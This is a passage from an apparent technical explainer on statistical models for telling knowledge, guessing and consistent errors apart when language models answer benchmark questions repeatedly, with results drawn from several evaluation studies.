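The row for five correct answers shows that the mixture can misclassify a question that fits none of its groups. If a model chooses only between two options and picks each five times, the mixture still gives a 99.7% probability that it guessed, because the algorithm divides each question among the available groups even when none of them fits.

Counting how often the model picks each of the four options helps separate confusion between two options from uniform guessing. A 5–5–0–0 tally is 1,024 times as likely from a model that wavers evenly between those two options as from a uniform guesser. The ratio is still about 341 if the model could have been confusing the correct option with any of the three wrong ones. A mixture of multinomials with a group for this kind of confusion would therefore classify the question correctly, but the tester has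 to think to include that group.

### How many trials the groups require

With too few trials, different mixes of questions and success rates can produce the same histogram of correct answers per question. Suppose one model knows 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Another model always misses about 31% of the questions and answers each of the others correctly about 80% of the time. If a tester asks each question twice, both models are expected to get two right on 43.75% of questions, one right on 22.5% and none right on 33.75%. Adding more questions would not help, because these expected proportions would stay identical. A third trial separates the models, since the first is expected to get all three right on 40.9% of questions and the second on 34.8%.

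Estimating a model with K groups requires at least 2K − 1 trials, which is three for two groups and five for three. The model has K success rates and K − 1 free shares, or 2K − 1 unknowns. A histogram from n trials has n + 1 bars, but they must add up to 100%, so it provides only n independent numbers. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) credits Blischke with proving in 1964 that 2K − 1 trials are also sufficient. According to *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022), later work extended the results to multinomial mixtures, which cover tallies of all four options.

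These minimums assume an unlimited supply of questions. With five trials, a uniform guesser gets no correct answers on 24% of questions, which makes guessed questions hard to tell from consistently missed ones. A 198-question test would therefore give only rough estimates of the share of each. Below the minimum, the likelihood has a long ridge instead of a single peak, and an estimate can fall almost anywhere along it (*Mixtures of Experts Models*, 2018).

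The rule also assumes that the tester knows the number of groups. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes that the histogram may not determine the success rates if they can take any number of values, so researchers usually assume a few groups or a standard curve.

We can still estimate the distribution of success rates without assuming groups. The observed shares correct exaggerate its spread, since questions with the same success rate of 55% can produce anything from two to nine correct answers in ten trials. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, proved that using the observed shares directly gives an error of order 1/√t for t trials, whereas a better method reduces it to order 1/t if there are enough questions. This error is the average distance the estimated success rates would have to move to match the true distribution. Vinayak,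 Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, showed that maximum likelihood achieves the better rate when t is below some constant times the logarithm of the number of questions. That logarithm is only 5.3 for the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, so the guarantee may not cover ten trials.

### When success rates vary within a group

A binomial group has a single success rate, but a model is unlikely to know all its "known" questions equally well. The *beta-binomial* distribution lets each question have its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). For example, α = 9 and β = 1 give an average success rate of 90%, with some questions well below it. With ten trials per question, 2.2% of questions would get five or fewer correct answers, compared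 with 0.16% if every question had a rate of 90%. A binomial mixture would tend to put these low-scoring questions in the guessed group.

The variance of the counts is larger than the binomial variance by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ = 1/(α + β + 1) is the correlation between two trials of the same question within the group. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this correlation for language models acting as judges. Seven open models judged whether a candidate answer agreed with a reference answer, ten times for each of 250 items under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. Within groups of items that had the same correct verdict according to human labels, this correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93 on the easier of the two datasets, so ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent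 ones.

This is consistent with the earlier evidence that separately seeded trials are independent, because that independence holds once a question's own success rate is fixed. But a judge that wrongly accepts an item nine times out of ten will probably accept it again on the next trial. More trials measure that tendency more precisely but add little evidence about whether the judge is right.

Zhang and Martinez also tested whether a mixture of two groups could estimate the judges' error rates without the human labels. They fitted it to 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. With binomial groups, the 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted items never contained the true value. The mixture also underestimated the sum of the wrong-acceptance and wrong-rejection rates in all 42 cases, typically by 0.31. Most counts were near zero or ten, and the binomial mixture treated such consistent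 judgments as accurate.

Beta-binomial groups did better than binomial ones. Their intervals for wrongly accepted items contained the true value in 19 of 21 cases on the easier dataset, but only 12 of 21 on the harder one. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the beta-binomial version still underestimated a total error rate of 0.25 by about 0.19, only slightly less than the binomial version's 0.22.

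Estimating the correlation also takes more trials. A model with two groups that share an unknown correlation generally needs five, because four can leave two very different solutions. In one example from the paper, two tests with different error rates give the same four-trial histogram. In the first, 50% of the items deserve acceptance and the correlation is 0.50, and in the second, 25% deserve it and the correlation is 0.71.

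Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, found similar two-peaked distributions in tests where the correct answers were known. They ran panels of 11 judges, using Llama-3.3-70B to detect made-up content and GPT-4 on a benchmark of human-aligned judgments. On most items, nearly all the judges were right or nearly all were wrong, whereas a single binomial predicts one peak in between. The error rate of majority voting also stayed level as the panel grew, although the binomial predicts that it would fall.

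Qu and colleagues fitted a model with two beta-binomial groups, one for easy items and one for hard ones, to 100 labelled items. The model reproduced both the peaks and the level error rate. Most of the improvement probably comes from having two groups, because each group's beta distribution is so narrow that it is almost the same as a single fixed success rate. The paper's update rule sets α and β to the total numbers of right and wrong judgments in a group, so 50 items with 11 judgments each give α + β = 550.

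The spread of success rates also affects forecasts. In the 100-question example, the model with three groups gets at least one correct answer in ten trials on 69% of questions, while the model with a 55% success rate on every question does so on nearly all of them. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes such forecasts with a beta-binomial model, fitted to ten samples on each of 1,400 questions at each token budget and configuration. But when *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a version of the beta curve to simulated success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the curve put too much weight near zero. On a real test, that error would exaggerate the number of consistently missed questions.

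### A hierarchical model of question difficulty

A tester who mainly wants a reliable average can leave the shape of the distribution open. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, treat a benchmark as a two-level process. Each question has a success rate p_i, drawn from an unknown distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each generated answer is then right with probability p_i. With n questions and k answers to each, the variance of the average score is

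(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n.

The first term is the randomness of repeated answers to the same question, and running more trials reduces it. The second is the variation in difficulty between questions, which can be reduced only by adding questions. In the earlier example, both models have a standard error of 5.0 percentage points after one trial per question. After ten trials, the standard error is still 4.6 points for the model with three groups but falls to 1.6 for the model with a uniform 55% success rate. These figures treat the 100 questions as a sample from a larger set. If the tester cares only about those 100 questions, the second term does not apply.

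Zhang and colleagues generated 50 answers per question from four open models on four benchmarks, with written reasoning and a temperature of 0.7. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, most per-question success rates were near 0 or 1. On the three harder benchmarks, the rates were spread across the whole range, and the paper compares this behaviour to random sampling. The spread is evidence of inconsistent answers but not of uniform guessing, which on a multiple-choice test would concentrate success rates around one divided by the number of options.

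Scores could vary greatly from one run to the next. The best and worst of the 50 runs differed by 18.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, but by only 2.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Item response theory

The methods so far study one model at a time. *Item response theory*, from educational testing, compares many test-takers on the same questions to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Balepur and colleagues explain why this can reveal more than a question's average success rate. A question that only the best model answers correctly is probably hard, while one that only the worst model answers correctly may be faulty, even though both have the same average success rate.

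The version with a guessing term is the three-parameter model. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) writes the probability that model i answers question j correctly as

P = c_j + (1 − c_j) × σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 (unrelated to the variance σ² above), θ_i is the model's ability and b_j is the question's difficulty. The discrimination a_j sets how steeply the success rate rises with ability. The guessing parameter c_j is the minimum success rate, which models with very low ability approach. With c_j = 0.25, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, and much weaker models succeed close to 25% of the time.

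The three-parameter model has the same form as the classical correction. A language model either knows the answer, with probability σ, or guesses and is right with probability c_j, so its chance of answering question j correctly is σ + (1 − σ)c_j. The three-parameter model lets σ vary with ability and difficulty, but it still doesn't account for consistent errors. When a tempting wrong option pushes the accuracy of weak language models below 25%, the fitted value of c_j simply falls.

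The floor doesn't have to represent random choice either. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fits the same formula to MGSM, a set of mathematics problems with open numerical answers and so no options to pick at random. It defines the parameter to cover any success that doesn't depend on knowledge. *Some Comments About Guessing*, a note from the Rasch school of measurement, objects that the parameter treats guessing as a property of the question that affects everyone equally. This is a serious problem for language models, since one may choose option A more often when guessing while another spreads its guesses evenly.

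These statistical models can easily incorporate repeated trials. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) use the number of correct answers over several trials, the probability a language model assigns to the correct option, or both, so they can include language models whose developers don't reveal probabilities. In their simulations, adding language models with probability data improved the estimates of question difficulty more than adding the same number with only right-or-wrong data. They warn that asking one language model again reduces noise but doesn't add another test-taker. Their formula also sets no minimum success rate for guessing, so it predicts that very weak language models will score near zero even on four-option questions.

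#### Using the wrong answers

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, track which wrong option a language model chooses. They start from the nominal response model, which gives each option k a score a_k × θ + c_k, where θ is the language model's ability, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. An option's probability can therefore rise or fall as ability increases. If a wrong answer takes some knowledge to find plausible and more to reject, models of middling ability might choose it most often.

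They add three features for language models. The first is a sharpness setting for each model, which works like an inverse temperature. The second is a preference for certain positions in the list. The third is a fallback set of position preferences that takes over as a question becomes harder relative to the model's ability. Guessing can therefore be uneven and depend on ability, which the three-parameter model does not allow.

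The weight on the fallback pattern, G, runs from 0 to 1 and blends the scores before the softmax, so it isn't the share of answers the model guesses. Suppose a model gives one of two options a 98% probability when it uses its knowledge and 50% when it falls back. With G = 0.5, the blended probability is 88%, whereas guessing on half of the trials would give 74%.

Fei and colleagues fitted this statistical model to 189 language models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. They recorded the probability of each option immediately after the question, at temperature 1 and without written reasoning. For single-letter answers, this directly gives the distribution that repeated trials would estimate. It does not measure how a language model would answer after reasoning.

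They tested the fit on combinations of model and question that they had held back:

| | Right or wrong predicted correctly | Chosen option predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best model using only right or wrong | 82.3% | 64.3% |
| Nominal response model, chosen options only | 81.5% | 67.0% |
| Full model | 84.0% | 70.7% |
| Full model without the fallback pattern | 83.8% | 70.5% |

Knowing which wrong option a model preferred increased the information about its ability by an average of 101%, so a tester could in principle reach the same precision with about half as many questions. Across 48 models, the estimated abilities also matched a public ranking based on human preferences better than raw accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.92 against 0.87.

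The evidence for the guessing component is much weaker. Removing the fallback pattern lowers the figure in either column by less than 0.2 percentage points. Removing the sharpness setting or the general position preference has a similarly small effect, but removing all three together lowers the accuracy of the right-or-wrong predictions by 2.3 points. The three features therefore seem able to replace one another. This is unsurprising for the fallback pattern and the position preference, since both describe a tendency to choose certain letters. The full model predicts answers well, but its fit can't show how many of them were guesses.

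### From a fitted group to knowledge

All of these methods find patterns in answers, and the tester decides which patterns to call "known", "guessed" and "missed". These labels can be badly wrong, as with the guesser from the previous section that picks A 90% of the time. If the options stay in a fixed order, a two-group binomial mixture would fit its histogram almost perfectly, with a success rate of 90% on a quarter of the questions and 3.3% on the rest. A tester would then report that the model knows 25% of the test. The classical correction is crude, but it would correctly estimate that the model knows none of the test, because the formula turns its 25% accuracy into zero.

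Questions may not fall into separate known, guessed and consistently missed groups. If success rates follow a single beta distribution with α = β = 0.5, the model gets zero out of ten correct on 17.6% of questions, ten on another 17.6%, and five on only 6.1%. The histogram has a peak at each end, but the success rates form one continuous range with no natural boundary between known and missed questions. Two peaks therefore show that the model is consistent on many questions, but not that there are two kinds of question.

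Without an answer key, a mixture model can even rank items in the wrong direction. It divides items into those the judge usually accepts and those it usually rejects, and its estimates depend on the assumption that accepted items are more often correct. That assumption was false in seven of the 42 cases that Zhang and Martinez studied. In those cases, the fitted probabilities ranked items worse than chance, with correct items tending to fall below incorrect ones.

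An answer key prevents that reversal, but the key can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues selected 18 GSM8K problems on which Llama 3.1 70B gave consistent answers and was right at most 10% of the time. On manual review, eight were mislabelled or ambiguous. A mixture model would have put all 18 in the "missed" group.

The ability scores in item response theory raise the same problem. Takayama and Shimizu define ability as performance within one benchmark and testing procedure, and they found that estimated ability shifted systematically between two leaderboards that used different procedures on the same questions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied factor analysis, a related method, to a public leaderboard. The dominant factor, which one might take for general ability, appeared to be largely a proxy for model size.

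A statistical model that fits the data better still can't distinguish knowledge from a shortcut that works every time, because both produce the same counts. To separate them, the tester has to change something that would affect the shortcut but not the knowledge, as shuffling the answer options does for position bias.

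## Repeated-trial experiments: how often models give the same answer

The SURE and UNSURE labels from the first section come from an experiment at IBM Research in Brazil, which Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues describe in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (2026). They asked open models each question ten times at each of the temperatures 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They tested 12 models on MMLU-Redux, a four-option test of general knowledge, and 14 on MedQA, a five-option medical exam, with some models tested on both. Most of the models had between two and eight billion parameters, and three had between 50 and 80 billion.

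Because most runs cut the answer off after three tokens, the results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

### Sure or unsure, right or wrong

The table shows some of the results on MMLU-Redux. As before, SURE means at least nine identical answers out of ten, and an UNSURE question counts as right if the correct option is the most frequent answer or tied for most frequent. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

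| Model | Temperature | Sure, right | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | Sure, wrong | Average accuracy | Accuracy when sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 43% | 18% | 29% | 10% | 59.0% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7 | 24% | 36% | 39% | 2% | 52.0% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 10% | 47% | 43% | 1% | 42.8% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 7% | 14% | 22% | 64.5% | 73% |
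| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 21% | 29% | 7% | 61.6% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80% | 1% | 1% | 18% | 80.5% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 78% | 2% | 4% | 16% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | 0.3 | 81% | 2% | 2% | 15% | 82.6% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | 1.0 | 77% | 6% | 7% | 10% | 82.3% | 88% |

As the temperature rises from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of questions on which Llama-3-8B is SURE falls from 53% to 11%, while its accuracy on those questions rises from 81% to 94%. The model doesn't change, but at a higher temperature it needs a stronger preference for an answer to repeat it nine times. For example, if it chooses between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1, it has a 15% chance of being SURE. At temperature 0.3, the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and that chance rises to 90%.

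A SURE label is therefore stronger evidence of a clear preference at temperature 1 than at 0.3. The label is also much rarer there, so someone who accepted only Llama-3-8B's SURE answers would get an answer to about one question in nine.

The answers to UNSURE questions aren't all guesses either. A uniform guesser would count as right on 34% of four-option questions, because the scoring rule accepts ties. At temperature 1, Llama-3-8B was right on about 52% of its UNSURE questions, so it must have had useful information about many of them, or an answering habit that happened to match the answer key.

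Llama-3.3-70B shows the opposite problem. It was SURE on 94% to 98% of the questions, depending on the temperature, and it was both SURE and wrong on 16% to 18% of all questions. At temperature 0.3, it was SURE on nearly all of the questions it got wrong, so discarding its UNSURE answers would remove almost none of its mistakes.

#### Size or training?

Pinhanez and colleagues suggest that limited consistency is mainly a problem of small models. The evidence for an effect of size alone is weak, because the comparison includes only three larger models and at least two of them were "instruct" versions, further trained to follow instructions. That training appears to have a large effect, since at temperature 1 the instruct version of Llama-3-8B was SURE on 50% of MMLU-Redux, compared with 11% for the base version of the same size.

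Further training on medical text can have a similar effect. MedLlama3, a small model fine-tuned for medicine, was SURE on 96% of MedQA questions at temperature 0.3 and on 88% at temperature 1. At the lower temperature, it was SURE but wrong on 24% of the questions. So a small model can be very consistent, at least on a test in its own specialty. Some of that consistency may come from test questions in the training data, but the researchers did not check for this.

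Other fine-tuned models were much less accurate when SURE. BioMistral-7B was SURE on 75% of MedQA questions at temperature 0.3 but right on only 34% of those. Since all ten trials presented the options in the same order, a preference for certain letters could explain some of the consistent wrong answers.

#### An odd result on MedQA

On MMLU-Redux, accuracy on SURE questions rose with temperature. On MedQA it usually fell or stayed about the same, and for some weak models it was close to zero. At temperature 0.3, Llama-1-7B was SURE on about 255 of MedQA's 1,273 questions (20%), but the share of questions on which it was both SURE and right rounds to zero. Guessing can't explain that many SURE labels. Repeating a favourite letter can't easily explain the lack of right answers, since about a fifth of the SURE answers, or 51, should have matched the key by luck.

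One possible explanation is that the script treated unreadable replies as another answer option. Ten unreadable replies would then count as ten identical wrong answers. The model's average accuracy at temperature 1 was 16.5%, below the 20% expected from guessing, which also suggests that many replies contained no usable letter.

The same fault could explain the different effect of temperature. Raising the temperature makes a weak model's real answers less consistent, but a reply that is unreadable every time still counts as SURE and wrong. Granite 3.1 8B Base, one of IBM's own models, fits this pattern. At temperature 1, it was SURE and wrong on 15% of MedQA and SURE and right on almost none. On MMLU-Redux, it was SURE and wrong on 1% and SURE and right on 10%. Without a separate count of unreadable replies, the MedQA results for weak models are poor evidence of how often those models repeat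 a wrong answer.

### Why the total barely moves

Average accuracy was nearly the same from one run to the next, even for models that changed many of their answers. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, another medical model, averaged 70.1% on MedQA over ten runs at temperature 0.7. The standard deviation was 0.7 percentage points, or about nine questions, although 40% of the questions were UNSURE.

The total number of correct answers is stable across runs because gains and losses cancel. If a question has success rate p, the model gets it right in exactly one of two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). The question adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Across all questions, the expected number that change between right and wrong is therefore twice the variance of the total.

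For Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a standard deviation of nine questions gives a variance of about 80, so between two runs about 80 questions should go from wrong to right and about 80 from right to wrong, roughly 160 in total. The estimate is rough because ten runs are too few to measure a variance precisely. The total is smaller than the number of UNSURE questions, about 510, partly because a model can switch between two wrong options without changing its score.

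*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran four model configurations twice at temperature zero on 6,596 prompts, which presented 902 of the GSM8K mathematics problems in several wordings each. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed between the two runs. For Qwen-3 8B, the result changed on roughly 145 prompts. Changes were about equally common in each direction, and accuracy did not shift systematically.

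The effect on individual problems was larger. When the researchers estimated how reliably each model solved a problem across its different wordings, the estimate changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of the problems. A model's total score can therefore be reproducible even if the questions it answers correctly change.

### What nine or ten identical answers prove

Cavalin and colleagues at IBM chose their threshold using the "minimum success guessing rate", which is the rate a model needs to reach a given count almost every time (see the section on guessing). But a model with a lower rate can still reach that count once, so it is a mistake to infer the minimum rate from a single result. The group gives the rate for every possible count on a five-option question, and the mistake is easy to see at the low counts.

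| At least this many correct out of 10 | "Minimum success guessing rate" | Chance of reaching the count at that rate | Chance for a uniform guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 99.96% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.93 | 99.97% | 0.6% |
| 9 | 0.99 | 99.6% | 0.0004% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 99.9% | 0.00001% |

If a model gets one answer right and nine wrong, the result does not prove that its success rate is at least 54%, the rate in the second column. The obvious estimate from one success in ten is 10%, and a uniform guesser gets at least one right 89% of the time. Ten correct answers don't prove the rate in the second column either, because a model with a success rate of 93% gets all ten right 48% of the time.

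Cavalin and colleagues treat answering a question correctly in every trial as a sign of "real knowledge", although a model using a reliable shortcut would get the same result. Their tests partly address this problem by changing the answer choices between trials.

The SURE label on a question near the boundary could also easily change if someone repeated the experiment. If a model gives its most likely answer to a question with probability 90%, the question will be labelled SURE in 74% of ten-trial experiments and UNSURE in the other 26%. When there are many questions, the share labelled SURE still describes the model's overall consistency well.

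### One hundred runs of GPQA Diamond

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, used far more trials per question. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times with each of four prompts at temperature zero.

They then calculated the share of questions each model passed under three standards: 100 correct answers out of 100, at least 90, and at least 51. They compared these shares with 25%, the average score from random guessing. The table shows the difference in percentage points for two of the prompts. The "formatted" prompt told the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is" followed by its choice, and the "unformatted" prompt left that instruction out.

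| Model and prompt | All 100 correct | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formatted | +5.1 | +11.1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-4o, unformatted | −3.5 | +5.1 | +20.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, formatted | +4.5 | +7.6 | +14.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, unformatted | −8.1 | −2.0 | +17.2 |

With the formatted prompt, GPT-4o answered about 30% of the questions correctly all 100 times, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 25% expected from random guessing. Meincke and colleagues concluded that neither model significantly outperformed random guessing by this standard, the strictest they used.

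That conclusion depends on the 25% baseline, which assumes an unusual guesser who picks one option for each question and repeats it on every trial. A guesser who picks a new option at random on every trial would almost never get a question right 100 times out of 100, and would get at least 51 right on only about one question in 50 million. Both models did far better than this second guesser under all three standards.

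GPT-4o passed many more questions at the 51 standard than at the 100 standard, so it clearly didn't repeat the same answer in every trial of every question. A guesser that did so would pass exactly the same questions under all three standards. Such a guesser is still a reasonable comparison at temperature zero, where a model with no knowledge might give the same letter every time.

Comparing a model with the repeating guesser can be misleading. With the unformatted prompt, GPT-4o mini got a perfect tally on about 17% of the questions, significantly fewer than the guesser, because it varied its answers more. It still passed about 42% of the questions at the majority standard, so it didn't know less than a guesser.

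A fairer test would include only questions where a model gave the same answer all 100 times and measure how often that answer was correct. If GPT-4o repeated itself perfectly on 60% of the questions, a guesser that repeated itself equally often would be right all 100 times on 15% of the test, half of GPT-4o's 30%. The published results don't include the number of questions with 100 identical wrong answers, so they can't be used to make the actual comparison.

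#### How the prompt changed the answers

Removing the formatting instruction significantly reduced the number of perfect tallies for both models but made no significant difference at the majority standard. The instruction seems to have affected consistency more than the models' most frequent answers. Free-form replies may be longer, which would leave more places for two runs to diverge, and some may have been harder for the script to parse.

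The other two prompts began with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's overall results with these two prompts did not differ significantly under any standard. But the polite prompt raised its success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another.

Meincke and colleagues picked out the largest differences after looking at all 198 questions, which exaggerates them somewhat, but luck alone is very unlikely to produce 60-point gaps between two sets of 100 independent trials. A more serious concern is that the trials may not have been independent, because variation at temperature zero can depend on how busy the servers are. If the two prompts ran at different times, server conditions could have contributed to the gaps.

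### Right at least once, or right every time

Researchers often summarise repeated trials with two measures that have confusingly similar names. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k are correct. If a model's success rate on a question is p and its trials are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If a model has a 55% chance of success on each independent trial, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials (pass@10) is 99.97%, while its chance of succeeding in all ten (pass^10) is 0.25%.

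On multiple-choice tests, pass@k heavily rewards guessing. With four options and ten tries, a uniform guesser gets at least one correct answer 94% of the time, so it would "solve" about 187 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. One correct answer among many tries is therefore almost no evidence that a model knows the answer.

The measure is more informative when a lucky guess is very unlikely. FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems whose answers are typically large integers or complicated symbolic expressions. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 of these problems and gives the expected score from random guessing as about zero.

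| Tries per question | GPT-5 on FrontierMath, solved at least once | Uniform guesser, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 25% |
| 2 | 35% | 44% |
| 4 | 39% | 68% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% |
| 16 | 45% | 99% |
| 32 | 46% | 99.99% |

GPT-5 and the guesser start at similar scores, but GPT-5's curve soon flattens. After 32 tries, more than half of the problems remained unsolved. If GPT-5 had a 29% success rate on every problem, it would almost certainly have solved them all by then, so its success rate on most of the unsolved ones must have been very low. Its score on a single run came from a limited group of problems that it could solve at least sometimes.

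Guessing rarely works on FrontierMath, so even a single correct answer is evidence that a model can find a solution, though not that it can do so reliably. GPT-5 solved an average of about 85 problems per run but 134 at least once, so it solved many problems in some runs and missed them in others. When Epoch AI combined these runs with those of other models, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI suggested that future gains could come from solving these problems more reliably as well as from solving problems that no run had solved. These results describe the models available in October 2025.

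#### How stronger models change the pattern

Three trials are enough to show a large gap between how often a model succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on 119 positions in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In one version of the test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 22.1% of single tries. It succeeded at least once in three tries on 38.7% of the positions, but on all three tries on only 5.9%.

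If the model always succeeded on the same positions, all three figures would be 22.1%. If every position had the same 22.1% success rate, the model would succeed at least once on 53% of them and all three times on 1%. The actual results lie between these cases, so the model did better on some positions than on others but succeeded consistently on few of them.

The 5.9% represents only seven positions, so the estimate is fragile. In about half of the random ten-position subsets the researchers drew, no position was solved on all three tries.

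A stronger model can outperform a weaker one mainly by being more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on root cause analysis, the task of finding what made a system fail. Each ran three times with several methods. Depending on the method, the share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved on some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol.

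With one of the methods, Luna solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases on its three runs, so a single run would have been a poor guide to its ability. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* warns that when methods are compared on one run of a weak model, the next run can reverse the result. So although totals were stable in the IBM experiment, they may not be on other kinds of task.

#### Humanity's First Exam

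The best models of late 2026 still give inconsistent answers to some easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions.

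The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict measure, family pass^4, a model passed a family of questions only if it answered all four versions correctly on repeated attempts. The same five models passed 85.8% of the families on average, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the highest-scoring model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

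Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right many times. If passing a family means answering each of its four versions correctly on all four attempts, a model needs 16 correct answers. A model with the same 97% success rate on every question would pass only 61% of families. The actual average is much higher, at 85.8%, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families, with nearly all answers to the rest correct.

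The five models also scored 100% on the lenient measure, family pass@4, which credits success in at least one of several attempts. Their failures therefore look more like inconsistency than complete inability. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since counting questions often have small answers. Four independent random guesses from 1 to 10 have a 34% chance of including the right number.

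Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. More reasoning may not help if the model has already misread the image.

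The gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly at least once in four attempts, and they preferred questions on which a failure would seem absurd. A random sample of everyday questions would probably produce a much smaller gap.

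## Studies of wrong answers that models repeat

Repeating a question alone can't expose an error that a model makes consistently. Several research groups have used answer keys to study how common such errors are, whether larger models make more of them, and whether different models make the same ones.

### Fifteen samples and one wrong answer

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked open models questions without answer options. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the temperature-zero answer. This standard is strict, since a single differing sample makes the error "inconsistent".

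The table shows their counts for TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
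| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay level or increase slightly as models grow, while inconsistent errors become much rarer. On TriviaQA, nearly all of the increase occurs among the smallest models, and the number of self-consistent errors peaks at seven or eight billion parameters. The share of errors that are self-consistent rises with each step up in model size in both model families. The low sampling temperature raises the self-consistent counts because it makes a model repeat its most likely answer more often.

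Some of the errors match common online misconceptions. When asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, one model always named aluminium, as several blogs do. The correct answer is magnesium. In another error, a model confused the new moon with the full moon. Tan and colleagues could not check the models' training data, so these examples only suggest that the errors came from it.

They also tested methods for detecting wrong answers. One, *semantic entropy*, sorts a model's samples into groups with the same meaning and calculates how evenly the samples are spread over the groups. High entropy is supposed to signal an error. The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A coin toss gives 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent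 ones.

That failure follows almost directly from the definition. If every sample of a wrong answer has the same meaning, its entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so a right answer can at best get the same score. If 90% of the right answers also have zero entropy, the expected AUROC is 0.45.

Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect errors from the model's internal activations rather than from agreement between its answers. When they trained and tested the probe on the same dataset, it scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. Repeated errors are therefore harder to tell from right answers even with access to the model's activations.

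### How often a repeated answer is wrong

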